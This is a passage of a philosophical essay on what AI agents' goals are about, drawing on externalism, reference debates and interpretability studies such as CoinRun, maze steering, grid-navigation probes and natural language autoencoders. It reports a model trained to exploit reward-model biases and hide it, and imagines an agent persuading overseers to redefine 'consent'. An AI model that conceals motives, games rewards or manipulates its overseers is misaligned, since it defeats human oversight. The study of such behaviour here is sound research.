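| Harm 1 and harm 5 | 4 | harm 1 | harm 5 |

The distances are identical, so the correlation is 1, but the agents disagree about every choice. As we saw with consent, having a concept doesn't determine its motivational role.

Measuring the states that drive the agents' choices, instead of their concepts of harm, wouldn't solve this. Suppose that each agent gives every plan a score and chooses the plan with the highest. The first agent scores the plans 0, −1 and −5, and the second scores them 0, 1 and 5. The distances between the scores are again 1, 5 and 4 in both agents, so the correlation is still 1. Laakso and Cottrell's method ignores reflections, and these two sets of scores are reflections of each other. Ignoring reflections helped when we compared colour networks, because it doesn't matter which end of a unit's scale stands for red, but with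 goals it removes the difference between seeking something and avoiding it.

An example from Fodor and Lepore shows why more measurements of the same kind won't help. In a certain group of neurons, one pattern of activity makes an animal flee. If we put the group into a larger brain and keep all the connections within it, the same pattern can occur without causing flight, because its effect depends on the neurons that the group is now connected to. Measuring the distances among the group's own states would show no change.

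To compare goals, a measure would have to include what the states do. It could simply record which of two plans each system chooses, as in the table, and count how often the systems agree. The two agents would then have a correlation of 1 for their concepts and an agreement of 0 out of 3 for their choices. The plans would have to differ in harm and be alike in other ways, because an agent that always chose the most harmful plan might only be choosing the cheapest. Even then, two agents might agree for different reasons. One could avoid harm because its state HARM lowers a plan's score, and another because harmful plans happen to resemble plans that its trainers punished. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change HARM directly and see whether the agent's choice changed.

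## Do language models borrow human meanings? (2020–2026)

The hospital gave the consent agent its goal in a typed instruction, "enrol only those who consent", rather than by arranging its inner states. People now give many AI systems their goals this way, so what a system's goal is about depends on what our words mean to it.

The instruction has a meaning whatever goes on inside the agent, because a person wrote it. If the agent enrols a patient who hasn't consented, it has failed to do what the hospital asked. It is less clear whether it has also failed at a goal of its own, since the word "consent" might mean something else to the agent, or nothing. Cappelen and Dever make a similar point about Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to injure people or let them come to harm. The law relies on our concepts of injury and harm, so we can't give it to an AI system that lacks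 them.

### The octopus and the postage stamp

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, retell their thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help fighting off a bear, the octopus can't give any, because it has never had access to the world the words describe. Bender and Koller thought more text would not solve the problem.

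Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that this argument assumes, without showing, that meaning depends on reference. We understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine could exist. We also understand "postage stamp" although nobody has considered everything that could be one. If a country made its stamps of glass, or tracked them entirely online, we could still recognise them as stamps because we know how stamps are connected with payment, letters and delivery. On this view, a version of conceptual role semantics, a model that has learned these connections has learned an important part of what "postage stamp" means.

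Text can teach a model such connections because people wrote it while using the concepts. Piantadosi and Hill compare this with working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity produces. Whether a particular model has learned the right connections is an empirical question, which they think we can answer only by examining how the model's internal states relate to one another, not by looking at its training data or architecture.

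Piantadosi and Hill's reply suits a concept like consent. They point out that a treaty remains valid if someone destroys the paper. A patient's consent likewise survives the loss of the form. Nobody could learn what consent is by looking at forms, whereas a model can learn from text how consent is connected with agreement, threats and withdrawal. But the consent agent and its duplicate learned from the same text, and their concepts have the same roles. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, both agents have an inner conception of what they call "consent", but this doesn't settle which society's standard either agent's goal is about.

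The octopus is also a poor analogy for today's agents. As van Duijn and colleagues note, an agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback from the world on its use of "delete". They add that this feedback mostly reaches the model as text, and changes its weights only if developers use it for further training. Feedback on "consent" would be even less direct. A patient who misunderstood the risks may never complain, and then nothing in the agent's dealings with the world would reveal the mistake.

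### Does a role need contents to work on?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make a more general argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meanings only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models' outputs mean nothing because the models lack those intentions.

They defend the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and would naturally take her to mean that. But what she said still seems false, so her intention must have helped to determine what "bat" meant. She has the required intention if a thought containing her concept of the animal led her to speak, even if she had no conscious plan.

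To support the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has no suitable thoughts. The model receives text as numbered fragments that often don't match whole words, and it represents "bat" by the same vector (list of numbers) whether the word means the animal or the club. Its training rewards it for predicting fragments, and the same architecture could process proteins instead.

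The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector that a model starts with. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, cite work from 2019 on the language model BERT, whose vector for an ambiguous word changes with the surrounding text. These later vectors form separate clusters for the word's different senses. If a model has one inner state for the animal and another for the cricket bat, and only one of them leads it to print "bat", it has something like the structure that Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe in Sita. They could reply that neither state has content, but their argument would then rest on that claim instead of on ambiguity.

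Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue against conceptual role semantics using its best case, a word like "and", which doesn't refer to anything. According to the theory, a system means *and* if it follows Peacocke's rules for the word, which allow it to infer each part from "A and B", and "A and B" from the two parts together. But a simple electronic component called an AND-gate follows the same pattern. It outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. The 1 and 0 might stand for high and low voltage, or for a bright and a dim light. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a system that follows the rules for "and" expresses *and* only if the things it combines already have content that can be true or false. They think a language model's states have no such content.

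We can make the problem worse for the theory. If 1 stands for "true", the gate computes "and". If 0 stands for "true", the same gate computes "or":

| Inputs | Output | With 1 as "true" | With 0 as "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | true, true: true | false, false: false |
| 1, 0 | 0 | true, false: false | false, true: true |
| 0, 1 | 0 | false, true: false | true, false: true |
| 0, 0 | 0 | false, false: false | true, true: true |

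So the pattern among the gate's states doesn't even distinguish "and" from "or".

Now suppose we install the gate in the consent agent. One input is 1 when a form has a signature, the other is 1 when the date is early enough, and the agent enrols the patient when the output is 1. We can read this as enrolling patients when "signed and on time" is true, or when "unsigned or late" is false. Both conditions cover the same patients, so the choice between "and" and "or" makes no difference to what the agent does. We also didn't have to assume that the 1s and 0s had content before we connected them to the forms and the enrolments.

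I think the argument shows that a pattern among symbols can't give them meaning if nothing connects the symbols to anything else. Two-factor theorists already accept this, which is why they add reference to conceptual role. The argument doesn't show that the parts must have content before they have a role. They might acquire both together, as they presumably do in a brain, whose patterns of firing we could also interpret in many ways. But a model trained only on text has no forms or patients to connect its symbols to, so its symbols can refer only through the text, if at all.

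### Luke and Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that training on text may be enough for a language model's words to refer to things in the world. Suppose that Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads a one-sentence article stating that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." His statement is false because it is about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it wouldn't be about anyone.

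The difference is that Luke's word has a history that leads back through other people's use of it to Peano. The words in a model's training data have such histories too. If a model learns "Peano" from the same article and prints the same sentence, perhaps its word also refers to Peano, although the model has had no contact with him and couldn't tell him from Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen. If Izzy learned to exchange messages normally, most people would accept that his words referred to things outside. The octopus argument is mainly about what a system can learn from text, and Mandelkern and Linzen answer that a speaker can refer to things without having learned much about them.

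On this view, the word "consent" in the consent agent's output would refer to consent, even though the agent enrols patients who haven't consented. The same word in its duplicate's output would refer to willing signatures. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a similar pair of models. One is trained on English, and the other on the texts of an imagined community whose language has the same grammar and statistics as English but very different meanings. The two models would end up with the same weights, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye take to show that models don't respond to meaning. An externalist can accept that and still say that the two models' words differ in reference, as Oscar's and Twin Oscar's do.

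Saul Kripke, whose theory of names Mandelkern and Linzen rely on, thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If you like the sound of "Napoleon" and give the name to your pet aardvark, you aren't referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think the required intention could be very slight, since small children can refer to things, but they leave open whether a model can have it, so they don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that models can inherit the reference of names from their training data even if they have no mental states at all.

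Koch, like Mandelkern and Linzen, draws a conclusion about words, and none of them tries to show that the model itself refers to anything. A photocopy of a consent form contains words that refer to consent, but the photocopier has no goals about consent. To show that the agent's goal is about consent, we would need to show that the inner state steering its choices inherits the word's reference. Showing that the word keeps its reference when the agent prints it would not be enough.

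### Water or oxygen, consent or signatures

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history can't determine its reference by itself. When we ask why something is so, we usually want to know why that rather than something else. The history of "water" explains why the word refers to H2O rather than XYZ, because XYZ played no part in it. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen, because whenever people used the word around H2O, they were also around oxygen.

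We might add that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who call pure H2O "water" but don't call pure oxygen "water". Ostertag replies that chemists' usage varies too. A chemist who asks for more warm water to heat a flask wants something different from one who is studying isotopes. We would have to explain how other speakers defer to just the right uses, which seems hard to do without mentioning what they believe or intend.

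The same problem arises for "consent", where it matters more. In most cases where hospitals have used the word, the patient both consented and signed willingly. If history alone determined reference, nothing would make the word refer to consent rather than to willing signatures. People's responses to cases with only one of the two seem to settle the matter, for example when a court decides that a patient who signed willingly but was misled didn't consent.

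Mandelkern and Linzen could reply that a newcomer doesn't have to solve this problem again. Other people had somehow settled, long before Luke used the name, that "Peano" refers to a man rather than to the man's left arm, and he took over the result. That seems right, but it leaves open what it takes to inherit a word's reference in this way. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if the model had the right intentions, or if reference didn't require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

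### Externalism without human speakers

*Making AI Intelligible* removes the need for intentions. It argues that looking for the meaning of an AI system's output in its computations is the same mistake as looking for a banknote's value in its molecules. A banknote has value because of how people use it, and the content of an AI system's states likewise depends on its surroundings and on society. The book then tries to replace the parts of externalist theories that apply only to humans. One result, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote, is that a system can refer to the dominant source of the relevant information in its training.

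Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has one vector for the name "Muhammad", whose dominant source might be the famous boxer. When the model tells some other Muhammad his credit score, its words would then be about the boxer. A defender could again appeal to the vectors that change with context. But the proposal has a similar difficulty with the word "consent". Suppose that most uses of the word in a model's training text came from websites that ask visitors to accept cookies, where clicking a button counts as consent whether or not anyone has read the terms. If a hospital told this model to enrol only people who consent, it might give the model a goal about something like clicking "accept".

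Cappelen and Dever later considered whether an AI system's contents might be alien, meaning that we have no words or concepts for them. For instance, a system that searches health records for the cause of early deaths might identify a factor that isn't a disease, a parasite or anything else we have a name for. We might then introduce a word for it, such as "gloobish", and defer to the system about its meaning. They distinguished two kinds of deference. In semantic deference, "gloobish" means "has whatever feature the system picks out", so the deference is part of the meaning. In metasemantic deference, the word means the feature itself, and our deference only explains how it came to mean that.

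The distinction also applies to an agent that defers to us. If the consent agent's deference is semantic, it wants to enrol only people who meet the condition that those around it call "consent". The duplicate wants the same thing, so this content is narrow. If the agent's deference is metasemantic, its goal is about consent itself, and the duplicate's goal is different.

Whether an agent's deference is semantic or metasemantic matters in practice to an overseer. If it is semantic, the agent could achieve its goal by persuading the ethics board to call any willing signature "consent", unless its goal refers to how the board uses the word now. If it is metasemantic, persuading the board wouldn't achieve the goal, because patients who had misunderstood the risks still wouldn't have consented in the sense the agent wanted.

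### What would count as deferring?

Mandelkern and Linzen mention an earlier argument by Patrick Butlin, who concluded in 2021 that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for plain language models, because the two have different functions. A plain language model only has to continue text, so it only needs to represent words, whereas a medical chatbot has to find out what is wrong with people. By this standard, the consent agent belongs with the chatbots.

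On Butlin's test, a system defers if it is disposed to change how it uses a concept and its associated word when it learns that experts use them differently. The consent agent would pass if it stopped counting signatures as sufficient after the ethics board corrected it. But it could seem to pass in at least three ways without deferring as Burge's patient does.

After the correction, the system might change only its words, describing misinformed patients as "not consenting" but still enrolling them. To check for this, the hospital would have to look at whom the system enrols next, preferably in cases where nobody mentions consent.

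The agent may also forget the correction and count signatures again the next day, if its weights are frozen and the correction exists only in one conversation. A patient who had to be told every morning what arthritis is would be an odd example of deference, and so would this agent, though we could say that it defers each time someone corrects it. An agent that writes the correction in a file and consults the file is a better example, at least if we count the file as part of the agent.

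Finally, the agent might accept correction from anyone. Burge's patient defers to a doctor, but presumably would not have deferred to a stranger who said that arthritis is a kind of fever. If a recruiter who is behind schedule can convince the agent that a nod counts as consent, the agent is deferring to whoever spoke last about what "consent" means, rather than to the people who know what consent requires.

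In *Reference without Deference*, Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch argue that speakers can share content without deferring to anyone, and that several founders of externalism, including Burge, never thought deference was necessary. On their view, an agent could ignore every correction and still mean consent by "consent". This makes shared meaning easier to achieve, but an overseer could no longer infer from it that the agent would listen to the board.

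### Goals written in ordinary words

AI companies also describe the values they want their systems to have in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. It defines "good values" as "genuine care and ethical motivation", combined with the practical wisdom to apply them well. This definition relies on readers already knowing what care and wisdom are. Because human writing helped to shape Claude, Anthropic expects it to reason with human concepts by default, and so also uses words such as "virtue" that people normally reserve for humans.

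If Claude gets its concepts from human text, an externalist can say that its word "virtue" is about whatever ours is about. To that extent, Anthropic's aim in the document is shared broad content. But Anthropic also wants Claude, in most cases, to understand its situation well enough to construct for itself any rule the company might have given it. Shared reference isn't enough for that. Luke's word refers to Peano, but he couldn't have told his friend anything true about Peano's work. To construct the right rules, a system needs the right conception, which is closer to what Loar called psychological content.

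The consent agent is in Luke's position. Even if it means what the ethics board means by "consent" and defers to the board, its incomplete understanding of consent will let misinformed patients into the trial until the board notices them.

A model that has read medical textbooks is unlikely to have such a thin notion of consent because of ignorance, since the textbooks explain that patients must understand the risks. It could still act on a thin notion. Van Duijn and colleagues describe what researchers in 2025 called "Potemkin understanding", in which a model defines a concept correctly and then fails to apply it. For example, models explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then got it wrong in ways that no person who could explain it would. An agent with this failing could tell the ethics board exactly what consent requires, and mean the word in the broad sense, but choose whom to enroll using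 something closer to "signed willingly".

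## Reading goals from a model's internal states (2022–2026)

If an agent can define consent correctly and still enrol people who have only signed, asking it about consent won't reveal whether it pursues consent or signatures. Researchers have therefore looked for goals inside AI systems, starting with small agents that play video games.

### The coin and the cheese

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. The layout changed from level to level, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places after training, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained with the coin moved in as few as 2 per cent of levels missed it much less often.

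The original training rewarded "get the coin" and "get to the end" equally, so the data were consistent with either as the content of the agent's goal. In another of their experiments, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When offered a red line or a yellow gem, the agents mostly went for the gem, although nothing in training had favoured colour over shape.

A two-factor theory explains the content of the CoinRun agent's goal by an inner and an outer factor. The inner factor is what the goal state does, and it favours the end of the level as the goal, since the agent doesn't turn aside for a coin. The outer factor is less helpful. If a state represents whatever it carried information about in training, this one could represent either the coin or the end of the level, because the two were always together. (Ostertag raised the same difficulty about water and oxygen.) We could appeal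 to the designers' purpose, which was to collect coins, but then the agent would fail at its own goal whenever it ran past a coin, which is a strange way to describe an agent that never seems to try for one.

In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network from the same project that steered a mouse through mazes. In training, the cheese had always been near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In a middle layer, the researchers found eleven channels, each a grid of units laid out like the maze, that were active where the cheese was. When they raised the activity of a single unit in one channel, at a place with no cheese, the mouse often went there. When they subtracted the difference that cheese normally makes to the network's activity, the mouse tended to ignore real cheese. Their control was only partial,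 since some squares were much harder to send the mouse to than others.

These channels are good candidates for a goal state, because changing them changed where the mouse went. But the experiment doesn't separate goals from beliefs. Activity at a certain square might mean "the cheese is here" or "go here", and a mouse with a new false belief about the cheese would behave like one with a new target. Choosing between these readings may be a mistake, since a system this simple might have a single state that is both a belief and a goal.

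The experiment also does not show that the goal is about cheese. Suppose another team had drawn the same yellow pixels to stand for a key and had ended up with an identical network. The same edits would have moved its mouse in the same way. Mini and colleagues measured the part of the content that the two networks share.

### What causes a state and what it causes

Chalmers illustrates the thought logger with a chess program's log of its goals and judgements. The consent agent's might look like this:

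- Goal: fill the trial.
- Goal: enrol only those who consent.
- Judgement (confidence 0.9): this patient has consented.
- Goal: enrol this patient.
- Action: submit the enrolment form.

A better version would also include "reason logging", which records the earlier entries that led to each later one. Here it would show that the agent based its judgement on the signature alone.

To write such a log, we need a way to infer contents from a system's activity. Chalmers finds that most theories of content rely on two kinds of evidence. The first, information, concerns what causes a state or correlates with it. If a unit becomes active when the system sees a cat, it may represent cats. The second, use, concerns what the state causes. If amplifying a unit makes the system talk about cats or look for them, that is also evidence that the unit represents cats. Information seems to work better for perception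 and use for abstract concepts, so many theories combine them.

Of the two main experimental methods, probing tests for information and intervention tests for use. In probing, researchers train a second, smaller program (a probe) to predict some fact about the world from a system's activity. In an intervention, they change the activity and see what else changes. Chalmers's example of combining the two is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello in 2023. The researchers could use probes to identify which squares held black tiles from the network's activity. When they altered the activity as if a black tile were white, the network made moves that suited the altered board. Mini and colleagues also combined the methods, finding the cheese channels by the information they carried and then testing whether the network used them.

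Chalmers doubts that probing extends to goals in any obvious way. To train a probe for a belief, we need to know when the believed proposition is true, which is easy in Othello. But an agent can have a goal whether or not it is fulfilled. The reservoir agent has the goal of a full reservoir at any water level, so we can't use the water level to label the training data for a goal probe. We would need to know the agent's goals independently.

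Finding the concepts in a goal also isn't enough to identify the goal. Chalmers points out that if KILL and HUMANS are both active, a system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and it could be representing either as a goal, a belief or a supposition. If we treat a goal as a scale plus a concept, as we did when comparing two agents that recruit patients, probes can help identify the concept, but we need an intervention to show that the concept moves the scale.

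### A language model looks for the exit

The fullest study that combines behaviour with evidence from a model's internal states is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, a text map of a square grid, with one character per cell, and told it to move to the goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells and from open floor to dense mazes. The researchers used ten grids for each combination of size and density, and the agent tried each grid ten times.

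On open floors, every step the agent took lay on a shortest route, but in the densest mazes only 67 per cent did. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. So the agent wasn't following a habit like the CoinRun agent's, which was to go right.

But some of the agent's behaviour didn't fit its instructions. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken steps were towards it. In another set, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent collected the key 67 per cent of the time and reached the goal 71 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent on the same grids without a key.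 Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys help players progress in games, and that this association competed with the instruction in the prompt. If so, "reach the goal square" accurately describes the instruction but omits part of what steers the agent.

They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity just before it began to reason. Given a cell's coordinates, a probe predicted whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A small neural network classified about 70 per cent of cells correctly. On grids where it reached 76 per cent, a simpler linear probe reached only 39 per cent. The decoded maps were blurred. They nearly always marked the true goal cell as the goal, but they often marked its neighbours too, and they identified walls poorly. When the researchers took only the most likely cell, it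 was on average less than two steps from the right place.

Such a map could help to distinguish an agent that isn't trying to reach the goal from one that is trying but is wrong about where things are. Arghal and colleagues worked out which steps would have been best if the decoded map had been accurate:

| Grid size | Steps that were best on the true grid | Steps that were best on the decoded map | Mistaken steps that were best on the decoded map |
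|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97% | 90% | 48% |
| 9 | 95% | 88% | 42% |
| 11 | 84% | 77% | 74% |
| 13 | 79% | 79% | 65% |
| 15 | 79% | 79% | 60% |

On average, about 58 per cent of the mistaken steps made sense on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. I find this evidence suggestive but not strong. Two of the four possible moves often lie on a shortest route, so some mistakes would make sense even on a randomly wrong map. The decoded maps also predicted the agent's steps no better than the true grids did, except when the researchers counted several likely positions for the agent and the goal, which makes it easier for a step to count as correct.

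Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. It identified the next move correctly 42 per cent of the time using activity from before the model reasoned, and 66 per cent using activity from afterwards (guessing would give 25). Its best result for the next five moves in the right order was only 7 per cent, using activity from before the reasoning, against 0.1 per cent by guessing. The map also became harder to decode after reasoning, as if information about the next move had replaced information about the grid.

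These results are evidence that the model's activity contains information about the map, including the goal's location, but the evidence that the agent relies on this information when it moves is much weaker. In preliminary tests, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a run in which the agent or the goal square was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, either where the model processes the grid or immediately before it outputs a move. Replacing the activity in one layer, at the places where the probes had read the map, had no effect.

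The probe labelled "goal" only finds where the goal square is. If the prompt had told the agent to stay as far from that square as possible, the agent would have needed the same information. The probe for moves comes closer to identifying the agent's goal, but the same next few moves may lead towards both the goal square and a key.

### Preferences inferred from choices

Probing for goals would be easier if we knew independently how much a system valued each outcome. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to infer this from models' choices. They asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, each described in a short sentence, and then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Larger models gave more coherent answers, so a single utility function fitted them better. Some of the resulting rankings were alarming. GPT-4o's answers,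 for example, implied that it valued lives in some countries several times as highly as lives in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes to predict these utilities from the models' internal states, and the probes worked better in larger models.

Later in 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that the format of the questions had produced some of these results. The models in Mazeika's study had to pick one of two outcomes. When Khan and colleagues let GPT-4o answer that it had no preference between people of different countries, it usually did. A forced choice may therefore make a slight leaning look like a settled value.

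Answering questions also differs from acting. A probe trained on the consent agent's answers might find a state that controls what the agent says in questionnaires but has no effect on whom it enrols. The state would count as evidence about the agent's goal only if changing it changed whom the agent enrols.

If a utility function passes that test, it is narrow, since two duplicates would give the same answers and have the same inner states. However, the sentences that describe the outcomes do not have narrow content. The consent agent and its duplicate would both rank "every patient consented" above "some patients did not", but on Burge's view they would be ranking different outcomes.

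### Does a goal have to be inside?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) challenge the whole search for a model's goals. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from internal states.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to sort points into two clusters, but the clusters were in different places. They then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't directly encode goals. Different sets of weights can carry out the same task, so there may be no common pattern for a probe to find.

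The result supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn. The weights did determine which task each network had learned, since we could identify the task by giving the network some points and seeing how it sorted them, but the probes couldn't extract the answer. Weights are also hard to probe, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the order of the weights a probe reads without changing what the network does. Conceptual role semantics predicts that some states of systems with the same goal will play similar roles, not that the systems will have similar weights. The probes in the grid study measured activity during a task, which is a better place to find such states.

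Their other argument is that a goal need not be completely encoded inside an agent. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow, and an astronaut who thinks she is travelling to the Evening Star until an astronomer explains that it is Venus. In both cases, facts about the environment help determine what the agent is looking for.

A two-factor theorist can accept both cases. The mouse's search has an inner part, which concerns yellow things, and perhaps a satisfaction condition that involves cheese. But only the inner part lets us predict what the mouse will do if we offer it a lemon. Someone who had inferred the goal of Langosco's agents from what training rewarded would have expected them to go to the red line, but they chose the yellow gem. Whether the mouse will chase lemons is not a matter of interpretation, even though the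 content involving cheese depends partly on things outside the mouse.

Rajcic and Søgaard are more persuasive about how finely we can specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it might or might not settle for cheese that it could eat only tomorrow. Researchers can exclude alternatives one at a time, by swapping the cheese or delaying the meal, but any finite set of tests leaves some open, as the CoinRun training did. Someone who reports a system's goal should therefore say which alternatives the tests excluded. For example, reporting that an agent wants consent means little if nobody has tested it on a patient who signed without understanding.

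### Putting inner states into English

Some agents store their goals in English. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe agents in a simulated town called Smallville, each made up of a language model and a file of notes. One agent's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program passed this goal to the language model, and the agent went around town inviting people and asking what they would like to do at the party.

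We can read the sentence that states such a goal without a probe, but the agent's goal depends on how it uses that sentence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Stalnaker's definition, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This principle is about use, and it doesn't settle whether the consent agent wants consent or only willing signatures until someone corrects the agent.

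Most inner states are lists of numbers, and several groups have trained language models to put these lists into words. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer questions about another model's activity, using examples with prepared answers. This training only covers cases where researchers already have some idea of the answer.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for right answers by training two models together. The first, which we can call the translator, receives a list of numbers from inside the target model and writes a description in English. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the numbers. If h is the original list, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

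‖h − R(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. A description is good, by this standard, if the reconstructor can get back from it to nearly the same numbers. In the finished systems, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

The descriptions can be informative. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words throughout the description. When they fed the resulting change back into the model, its rhyme changed about half the time. In another test, the user asked for an odd number but the instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised"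 in the description made the model much more likely to give an odd one. Both are tests of use, and the second is close to a test for a goal, because the edit changed which answer the model chose without naming either answer.

Auditors have also used the method to find a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented academic paper, which listed 52 biases in the programs that score AI answers during training. They then taught the model to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that automated auditors with a translator identified the underlying motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors with other tools.

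The descriptions also contain made-up details, such as a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were more reliable about themes than about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. But they could check only claims about the text the model had received, and we have no similar record of the model's goals.

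*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim mainly at a full account of a network's mechanisms, now concentrates more on safety work that could bring benefits within about 18 months. The change is partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's inner activity directly. Anthropic has used one such method, translators, in audits of two models before release, but in May 2026 it considered them too expensive to run on every word of a long transcript. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents a related technique that identifies the concepts a model is poised to put into words. This is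 a reading by use, since it looks at what a state is about to cause, but a model poised to say "consent" might be about to recommend either getting consent or skipping it.

### Whose content does the translation report?

Suppose we connect the same translator to both reservoir agents. Their inner states are identical, so it will describe both goals in the same words, perhaps "wants the reservoir full of water". The translation is narrow in the sense that it depends only on what is inside the agent. But in ordinary English "water" refers to H2O, so the description is right about the agent on Earth and wrong about its duplicate. The reference to H2O comes from the translator's language, not from the agent's inner states.

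We would do better to read the description with Stich and Walker's square brackets, as reporting the goal [the reservoir is full of water]. To infer the broad goal from this, we need to know where the agent learned its job. With a model trained on human text, we can often assume that its words and the translator's have the same background, so the ordinary reading is usually harmless.

The translator may also add beliefs of its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start it as a copy of the target model and first train it on another Claude model's summaries of the text the target received. It therefore learns how an outside reader would describe the text before it learns to reconstruct anything. In the search for the hidden motive, the copied weights already carried traces of the invented paper. When the translator's descriptions mentioned known biases in scoring programs, the idea could have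 come from the state it was describing or from its own weights. The auditors were right either way, because the translator began as a copy of the model they were investigating. A translator made from a different model could add a motive that the target didn't have.

The reconstruction score gives limited protection against such additions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing a description, or translating it into French, hardly affected the reconstruction. This suggests that the two models aren't using a hidden code, but it also means that the score can't distinguish between two descriptions that the reconstructor turns into the same numbers. If "the patient consented" and "the patient signed willingly" are such a pair, the score doesn't push the translator toward the more accurate one.

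For the consent agent, the worse choice is the more likely one. A translator that began as a copy of the agent would also call a willing signature "consent", so it might log "this patient has consented". A doctor on the ethics board would take that to mean the patient had understood the risks. In Loar's terms, the log would give the social content of the agent's judgement, but the board would need the psychological content.

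The board could find out by running the translator while the agent considers patients who signed and understood the risks, and again while it considers patients who signed without understanding them. If the descriptions don't differ, "consented" in the log may mean only that the patient signed willingly, though the translator might also have missed a difference. If they do differ, the agent represents whether patients understand. The researchers could then change that part of its activity and see whether the agent enrols different people.
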